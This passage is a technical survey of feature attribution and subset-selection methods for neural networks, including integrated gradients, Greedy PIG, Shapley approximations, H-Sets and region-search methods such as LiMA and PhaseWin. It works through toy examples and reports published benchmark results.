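| IG, with or without SmoothGrad | 3, 3, 2 | {1,2} | 6 |
| Guided IG | 3, 3, 2 | {1,2} | 6 |
| SAMP | 6, 0, 2 (or 0, 6, 2) | {1,3} or {2,3} | 8 |
| Shapley values | 3, 3, 2 | {1,2} | 6 |

SAMP succeeds because it recomputes the gradient after each move, which effectively makes it a greedy selection method. However, it treats the two eyes differently, since a tie-break decides which one gets the 6. Some arbitrariness like this is hard to avoid. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that scores for single features fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it shows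 that scores for groups can succeed. If the two eyes are grouped in the example, IG gives the group 6 and the collar 2, which is the right order.

Axiotis and colleagues compared methods on 1,466 ImageNet photographs by plotting the probability of the top class against the number of colour values kept. The area under this curve was 0.26 for IG, 0.26 for Guided IG, 0.19 for a version that follows a path of decreasing blur, and 0.44 for SmoothGrad applied to IG. For one photograph of a tabby cat, the 15,000 values that IG ranked highest, about a tenth of the total, gave "tabby" a probability of only 0.00003. Redundancy may not be the whole explanation, because the comparison ranked values by their absolute scores, so the sets could include values that count against the class.

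Zhang and colleagues report larger gains for SAMP. On 100 ImageNet images, its area under the insertion curve was 0.98, compared with 0.73 for IG and 0.70 for Guided IG, and it also did better on deletion. A refined version, which takes smaller steps and averages gradients over successive steps, reached 1.12 on insertion. A curve of plain probabilities can't have an area above 1, so these figures are not comparable with those of Axiotis and colleagues.

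*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIGMA, which uses no baseline. SIGMA starts from the original image and repeatedly changes all its pixels by small random amounts to estimate which direction lowers the network's confidence. It follows that direction until confidence falls below 1%. At each step it computes the gradient, rescales it so that its entries sum to the drop in confidence, and adds it to the total. SIGMA averages the results of seven such paths because the route is random.

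On 1,000 ImageNet images, SIGMA's area under the softmax information curve was 0.60 for InceptionV3, compared with 0.56 for IG and 0.53 for Guided IG. On a vision transformer, IG scored slightly higher than SIGMA, 0.76 to 0.75. Guided IG scored below IG on three of the four networks. Kapishnikov and colleagues, using a similar measure, had found Guided IG better than IG on all four networks they tested. The benefit of changing the path seems to depend heavily on the test.

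SIGMA also solves a different problem from subset selection. Its path ends at a noisy image that people still recognise but the network misclassifies, so the scores describe how small changes can fool the network. The path does not have to pass near the inputs that determine G(S), in which some features are set to their baseline values.

### Shapley values and their cost

Shapley values also come from paths, but each path switches on one unit at a time, and the method averages over every possible order. Shapley values equal IG whenever g is the multilinear extension. If each unit switches on at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, every order is equally likely. When a unit switches on at time t, each of the others is already on with probability t, so the unit's expected marginal gain is the slope of g in its coordinate at (t, t, …, t). Averaging this slope over t gives both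 the unit's Shapley value and its IG attribution.

Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values can differ when IG blends the input and baseline in the usual way, along a straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On this path x₁ is always the smaller, so IG gives it all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. The paper calls a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

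Exact Shapley values take too much computation because they average over every order in which the pixels can be switched on. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) puts the number of orders at about 3.2 × 10^1930 for an image of only 28 × 28 pixels. Sampling a few orders reduces the computation, but each order still takes one network run per pixel. MMBS switches on groups of m pixels in random order and uses IG to divide the credit within each group. It gives Shapley values when m = 1 and IG when all pixels are in one group. Even with large groups, its maps closely resemble sampled Shapley values and take orders of magnitude less computation.

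This family satisfies all the axioms that force the scores 3, 3 and 2, so no choice of m solves the redundancy problem. However, MMBS had better deletion scores than nine configurations of existing methods on all three networks that Schut and colleagues tested. That fits the example, where ranking both eyes first is the better order for deletion.

### The impossibility theorem and the reply to it

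*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these scores can also predict how the output responds to small changes near the input. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. Suppose a user sees only the score for income and must decide whether the output rises or falls with it. A coin flip is correct half the time on any network, so its probabilities of being correct on the least favourable rising network and the least favourable falling network sum to 1. The theorem states that with any complete and linear method, no way of reading the score can make this sum exceed 1.

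"Linear" has a weak meaning here. If a network is a sum of functions of one input each, then an input's score must depend only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, both qualify. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image or a set of training examples normally does.
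- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise-linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.

An example with one input feature shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input be x = 1. One network returns x. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness gives both a score of 1, although the first is rising at x = 1 and the second is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any score and any two local behaviours. The plain gradient distinguishes the two networks, and they prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

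A worst-case result over all possible networks might not hold for trained ones, so the paper also tests the methods on ten networks trained on each of eight datasets. In almost all the experiments, IG and SHAP were close to random guessing at determining which direction of change in a feature raises the output and whether the output is sensitive to the feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

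The theorem does not show that IG fails at choosing subsets. Selection depends on how the output changes when units switch between their original and baseline values, and with a single unit, completeness makes the IG score exactly equal to that change. IG's weakness at selection comes from interactions between units, which the theorem doesn't rely on. The paper's advice to define the task precisely and then use a method that optimises it directly still applies to selection. For detecting sensitivity, the paper proves that running the network on enough altered inputs works. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of the cases where the output is sensitive, with no false alarms.

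*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives this advice as a reason why the theorem does not apply to its method, which learns a ranking of a language model's components by gradient descent. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so completeness does not constrain the scores. More importantly, the method minimises a loss the user chooses. Schut and colleagues instead point to the deletion results of MMBS, which is complete and linear, as evidence that completeness and linearity limit performance on some tasks but not all.

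The argument of Arora and colleagues also applies to methods that search for a set with a high G(S), since they too optimise the stated task. Although the theorem doesn't apply to these methods, they may not find the best set, and the loan applicant still couldn't tell from a high G(S) whether to seek a higher income.

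## Selecting in rounds: greedy integrated gradients

Ranking by integrated gradients picks both eyes in the dog example because it scores each eye before selecting anything. The natural fix is to select one unit, keep it, and recompute the scores before selecting the next. Axiotis and colleagues published this method in November 2023 as Greedy PIG. PIG stands for "path integrated gradients", their term for IG, and a greedy algorithm makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it.

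### The algorithm

Greedy PIG uses the gradient of the continuous extension g and has two settings: the number of rounds, R, and the number of units to add in each round, z. It begins with an empty set S and a score of zero for every unit. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute IG with the units in S fixed at their original values. The path starts at the mask that keeps only S, and all the other units move together from 0 to 1.
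2. Find the z unselected units with the highest scores.
3. Record those scores as the units' attributions.
4. Add the units to S.

If U is the set of units not yet selected, the score of a unit i in U is

∫₀¹ ∂g(1_S + t·1_U)/∂w_i dt,

where 1_S and 1_U are masks with ones for the units in S and U respectively, and zeros elsewhere. An existing IG program can compute this without any changes. One only has to give it a baseline image that already contains the selected pixels, which then stay fixed because the difference x − x′ is zero for them.

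With R = 2 and z = 1, the first round on the dog example is ordinary IG, with scores of 3, 3 and 2. If the tie-break selects unit 1, setting w1 = 1 turns g into 6 + 2·w3. The slope along the whole path is then 0 for unit 2 and 2 for unit 3, so the second round gives them scores of 0 and 2, and the algorithm adds unit 3. The pair {1,3} has an output of 8, the best possible.

The second-round scores are also the exact marginal gains, because fixing unit 1 removes the only interaction in this example.

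Selecting in rounds gives up completeness. The recorded scores are 3 for unit 1 and 2 for unit 3, which sum to 5, although the output is 8. The scores within each round sum to the part of the output still missing (8 in the first round and 2 in the second), but the algorithm discards the scores of the units it doesn't select. Plain IG is the better choice for dividing the output among the inputs.

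In return, Greedy PIG's scores are less likely to be misleadingly negative. Axiotis and colleagues report that it returned no negative scores in practice, while IG almost always returns some. The earlier regression on two data points, where IG gives feature 1 a score of −1, suggests why. Greedy PIG first selects feature 2, which has a score of 6. With w2 = 1, g becomes −(1 − w1)², whose average slope is 1, so feature 1 now gets a score of +1 instead of the misleading −1.

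The setting z matters because scores do not change within a round. With z = 2, the algorithm would select both eyes in the first round. With a single round, it is the same as IG. Smaller values of z handle redundancy better but require more rounds, which must run one after another. An ordinary greedy algorithm would test every remaining unit by running the network with that unit added. For an image with 150,528 colour values, its first round would take 150,528 runs, compared with 20 gradient computations for a round of Greedy PIG with 20 steps.

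### One gradient per round

Axiotis and colleagues also describe Sequential Gradient, a variant that needs less computation and which they found competitive. It replaces the integral in each round with a single gradient, computed at the start of the path, where the units in S are present and everything else is at baseline. In the dog example, the first slopes are 6, 6 and 2, so it selects unit 1, which ties with unit 2. The next slopes are 0 for unit 2 and 2 for unit 3, so it selects unit 3 and finds a best pair with two gradient computations.

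If g is the multilinear extension, Sequential Gradient is the same as the ordinary greedy algorithm. The multilinear extension is linear in each mask entry, so its slope at the start equals the whole gain from adding the unit. With blending, the slope can change as the unit is added. In the regression example, adding feature 2 to the empty set improves G by 4, while its IG score is 6 and its slope at the start is 12. Feature 2 ranks first by all three measures, but a network whose output curves more sharply could easily produce the wrong order.

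A more serious problem arises when units are useful only in combination. Suppose that units 1 and 2 are the two halves of a street sign that is legible only as a whole, and that unit 3 is a lamp post that helps a little:

g(w) = 10·w1·w2 + 3·w3.

With no units present, the slopes are 0, 0 and 3, because half a sign adds nothing to the output without the other half. Sequential Gradient selects unit 3. The slopes for the two halves are still 0, so adding either one next leaves the output at 3. The ordinary greedy algorithm fails in the same way.

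Greedy PIG finds the sign. At the mask (t, t, t), the slope for each half is 10t, which averages 5, so the first-round scores are 5, 5 and 3. Once the algorithm has selected unit 1, unit 2 scores 10 and unit 3 scores 3. The selected pair {1,2} has an output of 10. The integral helps because its path passes through masks in which both halves are partly visible. (The recorded scores are 5 for the first half and 10 for the second, so ranking the units by score reverses the order in which the algorithm selected them.)

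Looking ahead like this can also lead to a worse selection, because the path ends at the full input, while the final set may contain only a few units. If the sign has three parts, with g = 12·w1·w2·w3 + 3·w4 and a limit of two units, the first-round scores are 4, 4, 4 and 3. Greedy PIG selects one part of the sign and then another, which gives g = 0. Sequential Gradient selects the lamp post, which gives g = 3.

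Heavy redundancy causes a different failure. Suppose the earlier dog with four redundant eyes also has a name tag worth 2, like the collar. IG gives each eye only 1.5, so Greedy PIG selects the collar. Fixing the collar doesn't change the eyes' scores, so it selects the name tag next, for a total of 4. Sequential Gradient finds a slope of 6 for every eye, selects one, and then adds the collar or the tag for a total of 8. Selecting in rounds therefore avoids picking a second copy of a feature, but only after the first copy has scored highly enough to be selected. This could matter for photographs, where hundreds of neighbouring pixels may carry nearly the same information.

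### Choices that the algorithm cannot undo

Some errors would remain even with exact marginal gains. Consider a film review with three sentences. Sentence a briefly praises both the acting and the music, sentence b discusses the acting at length, and sentence c discusses the music at length. Let the output be

g = b + c + 0.5a + 2(a + b − ab) + 2(a + c − ac).

The praise for the acting appears in a and b and is worth 2. The praise for the music appears in a and c and is also worth 2. The extra detail in each of b and c is worth 1, and the rest of a is worth 0.5.

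Selecting a alone gives an output of 4.5, while b or c alone gives 3. Their IG scores are 2.5, 2 and 2, so Greedy PIG selects a first. Both b and c then have a score of 1, and adding either brings the output to 5.5. But {b,c} gives 6, because the two detailed sentences cover everything important in a. Greedy PIG misses this pair because it starts with a, the best single choice.

| Example, with a limit of two units | IG, one ranking | Sequential Gradient | Greedy PIG | Best pair |
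|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two redundant eyes and a collar | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two halves of a sign and a lamp post | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Four redundant eyes, a collar and a tag | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Three sentences of a review | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

One remedy for the last case is to try swapping each selected unit for each unselected one at the end. Replacing a with c in {a,b} gives the best pair. With k units selected out of n, testing every swap once takes k(n − k) network runs. This is easy for ten sentences, but takes about two billion runs when 15,000 of 150,528 colour values are selected. For some kinds of set function, mathematicians have proved limits on how far a greedy algorithm's result can fall short of the best possible one.

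### Results on photographs

Axiotis and colleagues compared Greedy PIG with other methods on the same 1,466 ImageNet photographs and the same network, MobileNetV2. They ran Greedy PIG for 100 rounds of 20 steps and IG for 2,000 steps, so both used 2,000 gradient computations per image. If the rounds covered the whole image, each added about 1,500 colour values.

The area under the curve of top-class probability was 0.849 for Greedy PIG, compared with 0.264 for IG and 0.443 for IG smoothed with random noise. Axiotis and colleagues also compared the methods using the objective that matches the whole output distribution. That curve plots the KL divergence from the full output, so a lower area is better. The areas were 0.666 for Greedy PIG, 1.137 for smoothed IG and 2.081 for plain IG.

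These are large differences for the same amount of computation. However, Greedy PIG optimises almost exactly what the test measures, G(S) for the top k values, and IG does not. The result is therefore good evidence that selecting in rounds maximises G better, but weak evidence that the selected pixels better explain the network's decision on the original photograph.

A set can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the photograph. Because the units are single colour values, the method can keep the red value of a white pixel and leave green and blue at grey, which turns the pixel pink. Over thousands of such choices, a search that follows gradients might build patterns that the network responds to but nobody would recognise in the picture. A simple control would be to run the method for a class that is not in the photograph. If it reached a high probability for "teapot" on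 a photograph of a cat, its high probability for "cat" would mean much less.

The curves also leave out some of the variation between photographs. They show the median result at each value of k, which stays the same however badly a method does on the photographs below the median.

The paper's second image test is closer to independent evidence. Axiotis and colleagues took 1,500 random ImageNet photographs, chose those that the network classified most confidently, and arranged them in 25 two-by-two grids. For each class in a grid, they ran each attribution method and checked whether most of the top 15,000 values lay in the quadrant containing that class. Greedy PIG passed in 83 of the 100 cases and IG in 66. The advantage is probably real, though the sample is small and contains only photographs with confident predictions. Locating the right quadrant is also much easier than identifying which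 parts of an object the network used.

The paper adds rounds only to plain IG. Axiotis and colleagues note that one could add them to smoothed IG just as easily, but leave this to future work. Smoothing alone raised the area from 0.264 to 0.443, so combining it with rounds might do better than either alone.

Most later tests of greedy selection use a different algorithm, which divides the image into regions and tests them by running the network forwards, without gradients. *PhaseWin* (2026) compared this kind of search with a faster approximation on 27,000 pairs of classification results. The full greedy search's area under the insertion curve was 4.1 percentage points higher on average. Much of that lead came from images where it was ahead by more than ten points, and without them the gap was within 2%. The full search therefore seems to help a lot on some images and very little on most.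 It is unclear how far this applies to Greedy PIG, which selects individual colour values and estimates their gains from gradients.

The compute comparison is just as indirect. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports how many network runs each region-search method needs, but gives no number for gradient methods because a backward pass is a different kind of computation.

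### Selecting features for a whole dataset

The same algorithm can choose one set of table columns for a whole dataset instead of choosing features for a single input. Ideally, G(S) would be the highest log-likelihood a network could reach when trained on only the columns in S, but computing each value would take a full training run. Axiotis and colleagues instead keep an existing network's weights fixed and define G(S) as the log-likelihood the network gives to the correct labels when the columns outside S are at baseline. This version has gradients, which the algorithm can average over batches of examples.

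Fixing the weights can hide redundancy. Suppose two columns match in every row, and the network adds half of each. Removing one column halves the signal, so the fixed network appears to need both. A network trained on one column alone would give that column its full weight. Greedy PIG can therefore detect redundancy in how the network uses its inputs, but it can miss redundancy in the data.

Axiotis and colleagues tested the method on part of the Criteo dataset, which records whether people clicked on online advertisements and has 39 input columns. They trained a network with three hidden layers on all the columns, selected k columns with each method, and then trained a new network on only those k. The table gives the new network's cross-entropy loss on validation data (lower is better).

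| Selection method | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.4827 | 0.4641 | 0.4605 | 0.4533 |
| Sequential Gradient | 0.4728 | 0.4629 | 0.4551 | 0.4508 |
| Greedy PIG, 5 steps per round | 0.4723 | 0.4627 | 0.4531 | 0.4509 |

Greedy PIG beat IG at every k, but the gaps are small, ranging from 0.3% of the loss at k = 10 to about 2% at k = 5. The paper gives one figure for each setting and no spread over repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps. At k = 30, any method keeps most of the columns, so the selections can't differ much.

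Sequential Gradient did about as well as Greedy PIG with five steps, and very slightly better at k = 30. Every method used the same number of data batches, so Sequential Gradient, which computes only one gradient per round, could average that gradient over five times as many batches. At least on this dataset, a more precise gradient at one point worked about as well as rougher gradients at five points.

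This test is more demanding than the one on photographs because the networks that produce the final scores differ from the network whose gradients guided the selection. Greedy PIG's advantage is much smaller here, which is a reason not to expect its improvement on photographs to carry over to other tasks. The paper also applies Greedy PIG to the edges of graphs.

### Grouping units before selecting them

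Selecting in rounds deals with redundant units, but units can also depend on each other, as the two halves of the street sign do. One way to handle such units is to find them in advance and treat them as a single unit. The second derivatives of g can help find them. The second derivative is +10 for the two halves of the sign, because each half makes the other more valuable, and −6 for the dog's two eyes.

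If the two halves of the sign share one mask entry u, the function becomes 10u² + 3·w3. IG then assigns 10 to the sign and 3 to the lamp post. Sequential Gradient still fails because the slope of 10u² is zero at u = 0. The ordinary greedy algorithm now succeeds because it tests the whole sign at once.

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use second derivatives to group the features of a photograph. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, would have about 23 billion entries for 150,528 colour values, so their method computes only the rows that it needs:

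1. A separate network, Segment Anything, divides the photograph into regions. The method starts from the feature in these regions that has the highest IG score.
2. It computes this feature's row of the Hessian and adds every feature whose entry is above a threshold, 0.5 by default.
3. If the group is still below its size limit, which is 2,000 features for ImageNet, the method repeats step 2 from the features that it has just added.
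4. It sets aside the regions that contain the starting feature and begins a new group from the best feature in the remaining regions, until it has five groups.

Many image networks use ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of their logits are zero almost everywhere. To compute the Hessian, Mehrotra and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, so the groups reflect the interactions in a slightly different network.

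Because the threshold is positive, the method mainly detects features that reinforce each other and leaves out redundant ones. But H-Sets takes derivatives with respect to colour values instead of mask entries, which can reverse the sign. If one value is above its baseline and the other is below, a positive Hessian entry means that keeping one makes the other less useful.

H-Sets scores each group with a variant of IG. It takes the slope of the output in the direction that moves only the group's features towards their original values, averages the absolute value of this slope along the usual path, and sums the results over random subsets of the group. Because of the absolute values, a group that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it, which is a drawback when the aim is a sufficient set. The method also scores all the groups without fixing any of them, so two redundant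 groups could both rank highly. Using Greedy PIG to select whole groups would address both problems, since it uses signed slopes and recomputes them after each selection.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on 1,000 correctly classified images with each of four networks. They replaced the highest-ranked features with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels and measured how far accuracy fell. On ImageNet, H-Sets scored 0.34 and IG scored 0.13 with VGG16, but the gap was much smaller with ResNet101, at 0.26 and 0.23. This is a form of deletion test, so it favours necessary sets over sufficient ones. The main comparison doesn't include Greedy PIG. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the network, while IG took at most a quarter of a second.

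Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether Segment Anything, which picks out recognisable objects, would hide a network's reliance on something else. They trained a digit classifier on images in which a meaningless patch indicated the correct answer. H-Sets highlighted the patch even though the digit was a much more obvious object.

It is less clear how much the second derivatives contribute. With MobileNetV3, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.8, and limiting groups to 250 features gave a slightly better score than the default limit of 2,000. Starting from a random feature instead of the one with the highest IG score lowered the result for all four networks on both datasets, in one case from 0.26 to 0.17. Much of the improvement may therefore come from where the groups start. Building groups of the same size from the pixels around each starting point,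 without using the Hessian, would test this directly.

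## Searching over image regions, and what greedy selection can guarantee

Greedy PIG uses gradients because testing 150,528 colour values one at a time would take too many network runs. With only about 50 image regions, a greedy search can measure each marginal gain directly by running the network with that region added. This requires only the network's outputs, so it also works on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

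### Greedy search without gradients

The basic method has four steps:

1. Divide the image into n regions. Many methods use *superpixels*, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Add each remaining region in turn to the regions already kept (none at first), run the network, and record the output.
3. Keep the region that gives the highest output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k regions are selected, or until every region has a place in the ranking.

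With n regions, the first round takes n tests, the second n − 1, and so on, so a full ranking takes n(n + 1)/2 tests. That is 1,275 for 50 regions and 5,050 for 100. Stopping after choosing five of 50 regions takes only 240.

In the dog example, this search selects an eye and then the collar, just as Sequential Gradient did.

### The guarantee for submodular functions

A set function is *submodular* if a unit's marginal gain never grows as more units are kept. In symbols, whenever T includes all of S and unit i is in neither,

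G(S ∪ {i}) − G(S) ≥ G(T ∪ {i}) − G(T).

A function is *monotone* if adding a unit never lowers it. The dog example is both monotone and submodular, since the second eye's gain falls from 6 to 0 and the collar always adds 2. The street sign example is monotone but not submodular, because one half adds nothing alone but adds 10 once the other half is present.

In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if a function is monotone, submodular and never negative, the k units that greedy selection picks are worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible k units. The proof tracks the gap between the current value and the best one, which adding all k units of the best set would close. Because a unit's gain can only shrink as other units are added, the gains from adding each of these k units alone sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes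 at least 1/k of the gap. Greedy selection picks a unit at least that good in every round. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is less than 1/e.

For k = 2, greedy selection is guaranteed at least 75% of the best pair's score if the score is submodular. The score for the three-sentence film review is submodular, and its best pair scores 6, so greedy selection had to reach at least 4.5, and it reached 5.5.

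A weaker guarantee covers functions that are only nearly submodular. Let γ be the largest number, up to 1, for which the separate gains of any k or fewer new units sum to at least γ times their joint gain. Each round then closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap to the best value, so greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of that value. With γ = 0.5, this is 39%. Elenberg and colleagues call such functions "weakly submodular" in their 2017 paper. For the street sign, the separate gains of the two halves are 0 and their joint gain is 10, so γ is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Greedy selection gets 3 out of 10 there. Computing γ for a real photograph would mean checking an enormous number of sets, which greedy selection is meant to avoid.

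### How hard the exact problem is

Guarantees of this kind matter because no efficient method can solve every case exactly, unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied functions with binary inputs and a yes-or-no output. They call a set of inputs *δ-relevant* if fixing those inputs at their original values, and drawing all the others at random, leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. They proved two main results:

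- For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is complete for a class called NP^PP. The "NP" part comes from the number of candidate sets. The "PP" part comes from checking a single candidate, which means determining whether enough of the possible random values preserve the output.
- Sampling makes the check easy if one is willing to ignore borderline cases. But even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive number.

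The second result means that no efficient algorithm can guarantee to do much better in every case than keeping all d inputs. Keeping them all gives a set at most d times as large as necessary, and with α = 0.1 and 10,000 inputs, d^(1−α) is still about 4,000.

Both results describe the worst case over all Boolean circuits, which neural networks can simulate, so they don't show that the problem is hard for a particular trained image classifier. They also concern finding the smallest possible set when the other features get random values, rather than finding a set of size at most k when the other features get fixed baseline values. With a fixed baseline, checking a candidate set takes one run of the network, so only the search over sets remains hard.

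*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) cites a proof that the decision problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people can read line by line, so the difficulty does not come from neural networks being opaque.

### A score that combines sufficiency and necessity

Many region-search methods don't maximise G alone. If U is the set of all regions and U∖X is the set of regions outside X, they use a score of the form

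F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X).

The first term is the output with only X kept, which measures sufficiency. The other two terms give the drop in output when X is removed from the full image, which measures necessity. Each test of F takes two network runs, so ranking 50 regions takes about 2,550 runs.

In the dog example, F is 6 for each eye and 4 for the collar. Greedy search first selects one eye. The second eye would then add another 6 and the collar only 4, so the search selects the two redundant eyes.

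The eyes are the best pair to remove but not the best pair to keep, because the second eye adds nothing to sufficiency. It still scores well on F because the output collapses only when both eyes are gone.

F does better than G on the street sign. Adding half the sign to the baseline image doesn't raise the output, but removing either half from the full photograph lowers it by 10, so F scores each half 10 and the lamp post 6. The table shows the output when only the selected pair is kept, for the four examples from the discussion of Greedy PIG.

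| Example, with a limit of two units | Greedy search on G | Greedy search on F | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two redundant eyes and a collar | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Two halves of a sign and a lamp post | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Four redundant eyes, a collar and a tag | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Three sentences of a review | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

With four eyes, F no longer favours a second one, because removing two eyes leaves two others and the output doesn't change.

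### Why the guarantee does not apply

*PhaseWin* proves that F can't be submodular except in a trivial case. The proof starts from the fact that F(X) + F(U∖X) equals 2G(U) for every X, because the other terms cancel. Now take a region i and a set X that doesn't contain it, and let Y be all the regions other than i that are not in X. Applying the identity to X and to X ∪ {i} gives

F(X ∪ {i}) − F(X) = F(Y ∪ {i}) − F(Y).

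Adding region i to X therefore brings the same gain as adding it to Y. As X grows, Y shrinks. If F is submodular, the gain from adding i to X can't rise as X grows, and the gain from adding it to Y can't fall. The two gains are equal, so neither can change. F is then also *supermodular*, meaning that gains never shrink as the set grows, and a function with both properties is additive. Each region has a fixed weight, and the score of a set is the sum of its regions' weights.

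The dog example is one of these trivial cases, since F is 6 + 6 = 12 for the eyes and 6 + 4 = 10 for an eye and the collar. Every case where units interact only in pairs is also trivial. Each unit's weight is then twice its Shapley value, so selecting units in rounds using F gives the same units as ranking them once by Shapley value.

With four eyes, F is not additive. Greedy search gains 6 from the first eye, 4 from the collar, 4 from the tag, nothing from the next two eyes, and then 6 from the last eye. This late rise could not happen if F were monotone submodular, because each greedy gain would be at most as large as the one before.

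*PhaseWin* applies this test to real networks. On one photograph, the greedy gains for Grounding DINO, an object detector, mostly shrank but sometimes rose. For Florence-2, a model that handles images and text, they mostly grew. G isn't submodular either, since some regions overlap and others are useful only together. It also isn't monotone, because a distracting region can lower the output, as the dog's ear did in the photograph of the cat.

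The problem goes beyond images. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies the value functions behind sufficient sets and behind sets that change a prediction when altered. These functions are not monotone, submodular or supermodular in general for a single prediction, but they do have such properties when the explanation covers a model's behaviour across all inputs. Greedy guarantees are therefore more promising for choosing features for a whole dataset.

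Some papers still rely on the guarantee. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, state that their region-search objectives are monotone and submodular, and conclude that greedy selection reaches 63% of the best value. One of these objectives combines sufficiency and necessity terms with a variety term, which in the usual definition adds up each selected region's distance to its nearest selected neighbour. On its own, this term is not submodular, because a region adds 0 when selected first but 2 when selected after another region at distance 1. It is not monotone either, because adding an exact copy of one of those two regions lowers the score from 2 to 1.

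### LiMA: ranking from both ends

LiMA, the method that Chen and colleagues introduce in *Less is More*, saves time by filling the ranking from both ends. In each round, it does the following:

1. It tests every unranked region together with those already at the front, and puts the best one next in line at the front.
2. It takes the eight regions with the lowest scores from the same tests.
3. It tests each of these eight together with the regions already at the back, and puts the one with the lowest score next in line at the back.

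Each full round of tests therefore places two regions instead of one. For 49 regions, this takes 805 tests instead of 1,225, and at most 1,660 network runs instead of 2,500. The number of tests still grows with the square of the number of regions.

On ImageBind, a large network for several kinds of data, the shortcut cut the time per image from 32 to 20 seconds, but the area under the insertion curve fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The deletion score hardly changed. Insertion probably fell because a region can look useless early on but become valuable once another region is present, and by then LiMA may already have placed it at the end of the ranking.

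LiMA's objective resembles F, but it measures how closely the network's representation of the image matches the target class, and it weights sufficiency by 20 and necessity by 5. Two other terms, with very small weights, reward confident predictions and variety. The proof about F requires equal weights, so it doesn't cover this objective. But complementary regions still break submodularity. Chen and colleagues now state that they don't assume it, although their paper on an earlier version of the method had "submodular" in its title.

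The weights also affect which set scores highest. With weights of 20 and 5 in the dog example, an eye and the collar score 170 and the two eyes score 150, so greedy search now finds the best pair to keep. Some weight on necessity still seems useful. On photographs that ImageBind misclassified, removing the necessity term lowered the insertion area for the correct class from 0.47 to 0.29. Although insertion measures sufficiency, this drop is consistent with the street sign example, where the necessity term identifies regions that are valuable only together.

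### PhaseWin: reusing old measurements

PhaseWin reduces the number of runs further by not testing every region again after each selection. It works in phases:

1. **Anchor.** It measures the gain in F for every remaining region and selects the highest, which becomes the anchor.
2. **Pruning.** It compares the other gains with the anchor's. Regions with high gains enter a pool, those with middling gains wait for the next phase, and it discards those with very low gains.
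3. **Window.** It sorts the pool by these gains and puts the top regions, 16 by default for a 50-region image, in a window. It measures only the most promising ones again, then selects or postpones them, and refills the window from the pool.
4. **Exit.** When a new measurement falls too far below the reference gain, the phase ends and another full scan begins.

Suppose PhaseWin searches G in the dog example, with a pool threshold of half the anchor's gain and a discard threshold of one tenth of it. The first eye becomes the anchor with a gain of 6. The second eye also has a gain of 6 and enters the pool, while the collar, with a gain of 2, is left for a later scan. When PhaseWin measures the second eye's gain again, it is 0, so the phase ends, and the next scan selects the collar.

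Skipping measurements is safe if a region's gain can only shrink as more regions are selected, because its old gain is then an upper limit on its current one. If gains can rise, PhaseWin may miss a region that has become the best choice. In practice it discards very few regions, which limits this problem.

*PhaseWin* offers its own guarantee in place of the one for submodular functions. Under its assumptions, the selected set approaches 63% of the best F, minus a small error for each region, and the number of tests grows only in proportion to n. There are three assumptions:

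- The regions form blocks, such as "eyes" and "collar". Nearly all of F depends on which blocks have at least one selected region, and this part is monotone and submodular. Further regions from the same block add very little.
- Until a block has a selected region, at least one of its regions stays available.
- F stays between two linear functions of G. Without this, a high F may say nothing about G, and the paper gives an example where F is zero for every set while G varies.

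The first assumption conflicts with the paper's identity for F. Suppose a block contains two regions. Adding one of them to the empty set activates the block, so its gain must be large. By the identity, its gain must be equally large when every other region is already present. But the other region has already activated the block in that case, so under the assumption the gain must be small. The assumption and the identity are consistent only if every block contains a single region. The number of blocks then equals the number of regions, so the limit on the number of tests, which is proportional to their product, is again quadratic in the number of regions.

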